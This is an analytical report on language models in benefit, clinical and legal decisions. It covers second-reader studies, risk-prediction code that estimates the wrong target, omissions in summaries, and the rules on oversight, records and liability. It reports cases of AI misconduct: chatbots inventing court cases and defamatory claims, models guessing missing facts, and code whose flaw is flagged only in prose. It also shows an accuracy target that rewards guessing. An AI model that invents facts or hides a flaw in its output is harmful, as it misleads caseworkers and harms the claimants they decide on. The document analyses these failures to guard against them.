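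Both studies used GPT-4o, which is now old. Results for other second readers vary with the model and the instructions. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (2026), a test on Chinese emergency radiology reports, DeepSeek-R1 found 60.9 percent of the errors without examples and 84.4 percent with a few. The two radiology residents found 51.6 and 53.1 percent, and more senior radiologists found between 68.8 and 93.8 percent. Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, report that two older models, also given no examples, failed.

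A second reader also has to judge each case independently. Two readers who each miss 20 percent of errors will together miss 4 percent if their misses are independent, but 20 percent if the second copies the first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 US doctors a customised version of GPT-4 for difficult written cases. Doctors scored 75 percent with ordinary references, 82 percent when the model gave a second opinion and 85 percent when it went first. The second-opinion model was instructed to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer. The transcripts suggested that the answer influenced its analysis anyway, probably because the doctor had pasted both into the same prompt. An office can prevent this by not giving the model the caseworker's conclusion.

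The dispute over second readers is easier to resolve if alerts and green marks are considered separately. An alert such as "no temperature recorded" is verifiable because the officer can check the notes. A green mark amounts to a claim that nothing is wrong, which nobody can verify without repeating the work. Korom and colleagues report that physicians still found a treatment error in 34 percent of visits where the tool's last mark for treatment was green, compared with 68 percent where it was red. The marks were informative, but a clinic that skipped its own checks on green visits would have missed many errors.

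So the restriction can still allow models as second readers. After the caseworker has decided Ms Lind's claim, a council could let a model list possible problems with the claim and have the caseworker look up each one. The council shouldn't treat an empty list as approval.

### Code that runs and predicts the wrong thing

Code is a standard example of checkable output because it either runs or fails, and a test can compare its results with known answers. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) examined a mistake that such tests can miss. They asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write programs that predict risk from past records in child welfare, healthcare and employment.

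A child-welfare hotline worker who receives a report about a child can order an investigation or screen the report out. To decide, the worker needs to know how likely harm is if nobody intervenes. The records show whether each child was reported again within six months, but many families were investigated and helped, which may have prevented a second report. A program trained on all the records will rate similar children as low-risk even without intervention.

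The recorded rate of new reports can be much lower than the rate without intervention. Suppose an agency receives reports about 100 similar children. It investigates 80, and 8 of them have a new report. It screens out the other 20, and 10 of those have a new report. The recorded rate is 18 percent, but the rate without intervention is 50 percent. A program trained on all 100 would rank these children below a group whose risk is 25 percent whatever the agency does. The program could still pass the usual accuracy test on records held back from training, because the agency's intervention affected those outcomes too.

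The worker needs E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without intervention given X, the known facts about the case. The program estimates E[Y | X], the expected recorded outcome under the agency's past decisions. The simplest remedy is to train only on the children the agency screened out. This works if enough similar children were screened out and if the recorded facts cover everything that affected both the agency's decision and the risk. If workers investigated the 80 children because of something they heard on the phone and never wrote down, 50 percent is the wrong figure for those children.

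Zhang and Coston varied how much the prompt explained. The table shows the percentage of responses whose code used a suitable method. The older group is six models tested in August 2026. The newer group is five models tested in September, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

| Prompt | Models | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | older | 0 | 0 | 20 |
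| | newer | 23 | 2 | 78 |
| Plain account of how decisions affect outcomes | older | 51 | 57 | 51 |
| | newer | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Target, assumption and method all specified | older | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| | newer | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The researchers suspect that the models did better on employment because that dataset is famous in research on cause and effect. They had a judge model read the code instead of running it, and its judgments matched one researcher's on 104 of 105 responses from the newer models. One could also object that the prompt without guidance never stated which risk to estimate, so predicting the recorded outcome was a defensible reading. But a hurried analyst may leave out the same detail, and a good statistician would ask which risk was meant.

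Without guidance, 57 percent of the newer models' child-welfare responses explained that past decisions affect the outcomes but included code that made no allowance for this. Most of those responses (63 of 86) warned that the code didn't estimate risk without intervention, but an analyst who only ran the code would miss the warning. Even when the prompt told the newer models to train on untreated cases, only 21 percent of the responses with suitable code mentioned any assumption that the method needs.

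Human review of such choices may be weak. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment by Herdağdelen and colleagues, who secretly gave AI agents random preferences about how to analyse data. Expert analysts went along with the agent in 86 percent of their choices. The consequences can be serious. A widely used healthcare algorithm predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their needs. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients, yet Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

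Risk-prediction code therefore belongs in two places on the scale. A machine can check whether it runs and calculates correctly, but whether it predicts the right quantity is a matter of expert judgement. An office that commissions such code should write down the decision, the outcome it needs and the effect of past decisions before it asks a model for anything. With the newer models, a few plain sentences were enough. (Asking a language model to predict reoffending directly is no way round the problem. In a comparison by Mallari and colleagues, which the paper also cites, such models generally did worse than both people and traditional statistical programs.)

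### What a summary leaves out

Tracing each sentence of a summary to its source in the file can verify what the summary contains, but not whether it omits something important. Suppose Ms Lind's file includes a note of a phone call in which she mentioned working a lot of overtime in October. A summary that gives her August and September pay and quotes the farm-work rule but omits the call would pass this check. The caseworker would then miss the only clue that her October pay might be well above $1,330.

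Two separate measures are needed:

support = supported statements / all statements in the summary,

coverage = relevant facts in the summary / relevant facts in the file.

A one-sentence summary has perfect support if the sentence is true, even if it leaves out most of the relevant facts. Coverage is harder to measure because somebody has to read the file and decide what is relevant. The chance of complete coverage also falls quickly as files grow. If a file has 12 relevant facts and a model includes each with a probability of 97 percent, independently of the others, about 31 percent of its summaries will leave out at least one.

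In the cardiology trial, cardiologists reported omissions by AMIE in only about 6 percent of cases, but these included a past heart attack mentioned in a stress test and scans that the patient had already had. Unassisted cardiologists left out important content far more often, so simply having people write the summaries wouldn't solve the problem.

Requiring a month-by-month list of hospital pay in the summary would partly help, but such a list works only for facts the council knows it needs. It won't include the phone call, which matters only because of what Ms Lind happened to mention.

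The council can measure how often the model leaves out unexpected facts. It could add one relevant sentence to each of 100 old files, varying its position and wording, and count how many summaries omit it. If 8 do, a caseworker who relies on the summary alone will miss such a fact in roughly one file in 12. The council can then decide which claims to read in full, starting with those it is about to refuse.

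## What laws, professional rules and providers' policies require

The council can decide some of this itself, within limits set by the law, professional rules and its supplier's terms. Different rules require users to check a model's output, keep a person in charge, keep records, explain the decision, or avoid using a model at all. Statutes and court rules bind everyone they cover. A government directive binds only that government's own departments, official guidance usually binds nobody, and a supplier's terms bind its customers by contract.

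### Checking before use

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which applies to judges in England and Wales and their staff, does not recommend using AI tools for legal research or legal analysis. Judges may use the tools to find material they would recognise as correct, but the guidance advises against relying on them for new information that a judge can't check. A judge hearing Ms Lind's appeal would therefore go against the guidance by asking a chatbot whether farm earnings count.

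The guidance lists summarising as a potentially useful task, but judges must still read the underlying documents, so they shouldn't miss a fact that the summary leaves out. The guidance isn't law, though judges are personally responsible for everything produced in their name. They don't generally have to describe how they prepared a judgment, so Ms Lind might never learn that the judge had used a chatbot.

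Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which is much older than language models, binds lawyers in US federal courts. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its arguments or that there is a serious case for changing the law. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* used this rule in 2023 to impose a $5,000 penalty over court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024), which is only advisory, adds that how much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. In England, the High Court warned in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025) that lawyers who cite fake cases risk proceedings for contempt of court.

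Rule 11 also covers facts, and it comes close to forbidding gap-filling. A lawyer who makes a factual claim must either have evidence for it or identify it as one that further investigation will probably support. A lawyer could therefore write that payroll records will probably show October pay of about $1,330, but not simply that the hospital paid Ms Lind $1,330.

In American medicine, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether health professionals can check its recommendations. A 2016 statute exempts software from device regulation if it meets four criteria: it must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, it must support a health professional rather than a patient, and it must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA, the US medicines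 and devices regulator, explains how it interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), but this guidance, unlike the statute, is not legally binding.

For the last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers list the inputs the software needs, and that the output show the clinician any that are missing, corrupted or unexpected. For example, a program that estimates stroke risk would show the doctor that information about previous strokes was missing from the patient's record. This is the clearest treatment of case gaps in the official guidance described here.

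The FDA also recognises automation bias. It doesn't exempt software for urgent decisions, because a clinician would have too little time to review the reasons for its recommendations. For instance, software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble can be exempt, but not if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) objects that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

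The criterion depends on whether a clinician could review the basis for the software's recommendation, even though clinicians who can check often don't. The FDA also now tolerates software that gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. But a language model may dismiss the alternatives too early if it treats missing information in the record as a normal finding.

### Keeping a person in charge

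US federal agencies must follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. It sets extra requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on someone's rights or safety. An official's approval of the decision doesn't by itself take the AI out of this category. Under the memo, AI is presumed to be high-impact when agencies use it as a principal basis for ruling on benefits, detecting fraud or setting penalties.

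Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects, and someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review the assessment. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators and maintain suitable human oversight. It must also give affected people access to a timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to document all this, and OMB requires them to stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply. There are exceptions for small pilots, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.

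An agency could argue that a model's summary is only background for the official who decides, not the "principal basis" for the decision, even if the official reads nothing else. The Federation of American Scientists warns of fragmented governance and uneven protection for the people most affected. The memo also doesn't cover state agencies, which run unemployment insurance. Its definition of AI leaves out programs that only follow rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't cover a federal version of Michigan's MiDAS.

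Canada's federal rules cover more of the ways a model can influence a decision. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies even to systems that only assist an official, such as a chatbot that recommends a course of action or a summary used to decide eligibility. It also covers pilots that affect real clients. Simple programs that apply clear legal criteria or published formulas are exempt. Michigan's agency made its own choice to divide by 13, so a Canadian federal program that did the same would probably be covered.

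The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds about 97 federal institutions, though not the Canada Revenue Agency. Its 2023 text sorts systems into four levels by the impact of their decisions. A system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

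In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. HSF Kramer's *What is ADM?* (2025) lists the safeguards that then apply, including information about the decision's logic and a chance to challenge the decision or ask for human intervention.

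The EU's Court of Justice has made it harder for organisations to avoid limits on automated decisions by having a person sign each one. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The court ruled in December 2023 that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on that score. The same reasoning could well apply to a language model whose recommendations caseworkers almost always approve.

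The UK, by contrast, replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026, changing a general ban with exceptions into general permission with safeguards (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). A decision now counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, which some organisations misjudge. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment and concluded that many were "likely relying on solely automated decisions" (quoted in Chambers and Partners, *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*). In *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), the ICO tells employers to test regularly for bias and to explain to applicants how they can ask for a human review.

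In its guidance, the Dutch data protection authority wants reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm never received, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. For Ms Lind's claim, that would include the note of the phone call about her overtime. The guidance interprets a binding law but isn't binding itself.

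### Keeping records

The EU's AI Act, which is binding, classes systems as high-risk if public bodies use them to assess eligibility for essential benefits or if they assess people's creditworthiness. A high-risk system must automatically log events while it operates, and the organisation using it must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. The organisation must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The system's design must help them stay aware of automation bias and let them override the output.

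A supplier can avoid these duties if its system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, doesn't materially influence the decision and doesn't profile people. A supplier might say that a tool that copies pay figures into a form meets these conditions. But if the tool invents a figure for October, that figure can determine the decision.

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply until 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment setting these dates became law in July. Morgan Lewis' *Changes to EU AI Act Deadlines* (2026) attributes the delay largely to slow work on the technical standards that would turn the Act's general requirements into practical steps. The GDPR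 still applies in the meantime.

Even when the duties apply, a log that meets the legal requirements may not contain enough information for an auditor. The Act describes what logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring how the system operates, but it doesn't specifically require a benefits office to store the full prompt and output. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. Michigan's agency finished its review two years after it stopped issuing automatic fraud rulings, and many of the findings it reviewed were even older. An office that deleted its logs after six months would have had little left to review.

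Canada's 2023 text goes further by requiring departments to document automated decisions and keep the data traceable. If they use proprietary software, they must also hold every released version of its components and keep the right to test them or have outsiders audit them. Keeping every version would solve the problem of a supplier withdrawing the one that decided Ms Lind's claim. But it's hard to see how a department could meet this requirement with a commercial model it can reach only over the internet, because developers seldom hand over the weights.

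### Explaining the decision

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice ruled that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Handing over a complex formula wouldn't be enough, but showing how a change in the data would have changed the result might be. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

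An explanation of this kind would have helped Ms Lind. If the council had written that she would qualify with October pay below $1,540, she could have asked which October figure it had used and learned that it never had the slip. The council can work out that threshold from its own rules, without relying on the model's explanation of its output.

The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For systems at the higher impact levels, Canada's directive requires any refusal of a benefit to come with a plain-language explanation.

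Australia's new requirement is weaker. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the country's privacy principles must include information about automated decisions in their privacy policies, according to Allens' *Automated decision-making transparency* (2026). People can learn from such a general notice that a program helps to decide claims, but not why their own claim was refused. Allens adds that several key terms remain unclear, including when a program's work is "substantially and directly related" to making a decision.

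### What providers allow

Few laws ban language models from a whole field. The EU's AI Act prohibits some practices, such as using a person's profile alone to predict whether they will commit a crime. For most offices, the provider's terms are more likely than the law to rule out a particular use.

The version of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect in September 2025 sets extra requirements for high-risk uses in areas such as law, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment and housing. A qualified professional must review the content or decision before it becomes final, and the customer must disclose that it uses AI. These requirements apply to consumer-facing uses, but not to dealings between businesses. A tool that only caseworkers see is a borderline case, because the claimant receives the result without using the tool.

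OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas that include credit, employment, medicine, law and essential government services. They also prohibit tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. OpenAI's terms for individual users are stricter and forbid using output about a person for any purpose that could have a legal or material effect on that person, such as a decision about credit or housing. A caseworker who pasted Ms Lind's file into a personal ChatGPT account and used the answer to refuse her would break these terms, and probably data protection law.

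The providers' policies require a reviewer but set no standard for the review, so an office could comply by having someone approve forty files in a morning. A provider can suspend a customer who breaks its terms, but it usually can't tell whether a caseworker read the file before approving a refusal. Ms Lind isn't a party to the contract and ordinarily couldn't enforce it.

### Who answers for an invented statement

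Courts have begun to decide who is responsible when a model's invention causes harm. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, mention an early dispute in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a discount after flying. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate him. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. (The chatbot may have been an older kind of program.)

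In September 2025, the regional court in Hamburg, Germany, issued an interim injunction barring xAI from repeating a statement made by its chatbot Grok. Grok had stated on the social network X that Campact, a campaign group funded by donations, received taxpayers' money. The court treated this as xAI's own statement.

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached a different result in a case reported in January 2026. A chatbot had given a user false information about a university and promised him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. He sued the developer for 9,999 yuan and lost. The court held that the chatbot's promise didn't bind the developer, and that the developer was liable only if it was at fault. The court found no fault because the developer had warned users about errors and taken reasonable steps to reduce them.

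OpenAI won a similar case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in the US state of Georgia in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The journalist checked the claim, didn't believe it and published nothing. The court ruled against Walters partly because OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and partly because he hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent or that the claim had harmed him.

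These rulings come from different legal systems, mostly from lower courts, and conflict less than they first appear to. xAI lost over a public statement, and the court only ordered it to stop. The two developers that won had been sued for money over falsehoods in private conversations that had done little harm. Air Canada's position is the closest to a council's, because it had put the chatbot on its own website to advise its customers.

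None of the four cases concerned an official decision based on an invented fact. Someone in Ms Lind's position would normally appeal against the council's decision, and the council could hardly defend its October figure by saying that the supplier had warned it about errors. Michigan's courts let claimants seek damages from the state over MiDAS, even though a contractor's program had made the rulings.

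### What the rules leave out

Most of these rules ask for accuracy, testing or oversight in general terms. Few of them deal with a fact that is missing from the file:

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires when a fact is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 11 | Lawyers and parties in US federal civil cases | Identify a factual claim that still lacks evidence |
| FDA guidance | Nobody, though the statute behind it binds | Show the clinician which inputs are missing |
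| Dutch guidance | Nobody, though the GDPR binds | Consider relevant factors beyond the system's inputs |
| OMB memo | US federal agencies | Nothing specific; tests must reflect expected real-world outcomes |
| Canadian directive, 2023 text | Most federal departments | Nothing specific; data must be relevant, accurate and up to date |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Suppliers and users, from December 2027 | Nothing specific; input data must be relevant and representative |

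Ms Lind's file could pass Canada's data-quality test without the October slip, because her August and September slips are relevant, accurate and up to date. A US federal agency could likewise meet the OMB memo's testing requirement by testing its system only on complete files, if it judged those files realistic. An agency that took the memo's phrase "real-world outcomes" seriously would also test on incomplete files, but under the memo that decision is the agency's.

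Li and colleagues argue that EU law puts accuracy at the centre of compliance, while American rules are more flexible but leave gaps between sectors. They warn of an "accuracy paradox", in which people trust a system more when it makes fewer obvious errors, so they check it less and are more easily misled by the errors that remain. They want regulators to consider, as well as accuracy, whether a system expresses uncertainty, whether users can question it and whether it narrows the range of views people encounter.

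The argument is mostly conceptual, and its concern about diverse views matters less for a benefit claim, where the rules normally give one right result. But its point about trust fits the earlier calculation in which a better model led to more wrong decisions because caseworkers shortened their checks.

An accuracy target can also directly reward guessing. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 claims lack a fact that could change the result. One system guesses the fact in all 50 and gets 40 results right by chance, while a second system asks for the missing fact every time. Both decide the other 950 correctly. If the target counts only correct decisions on first handling, the system that guesses scores 99 percent and the one that asks scores 95 percent. A regulator that set the target at 98 percent would wrongly approve the first system and reject the second.

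A regulator could avoid this by requiring offices to run the auditor's test with deleted facts before launch and after every change of model, and to report those results separately. OMB already lets agencies that can't inspect a supplier's model test it by sending queries and observing the output, which is all the access a test with deleted facts needs.
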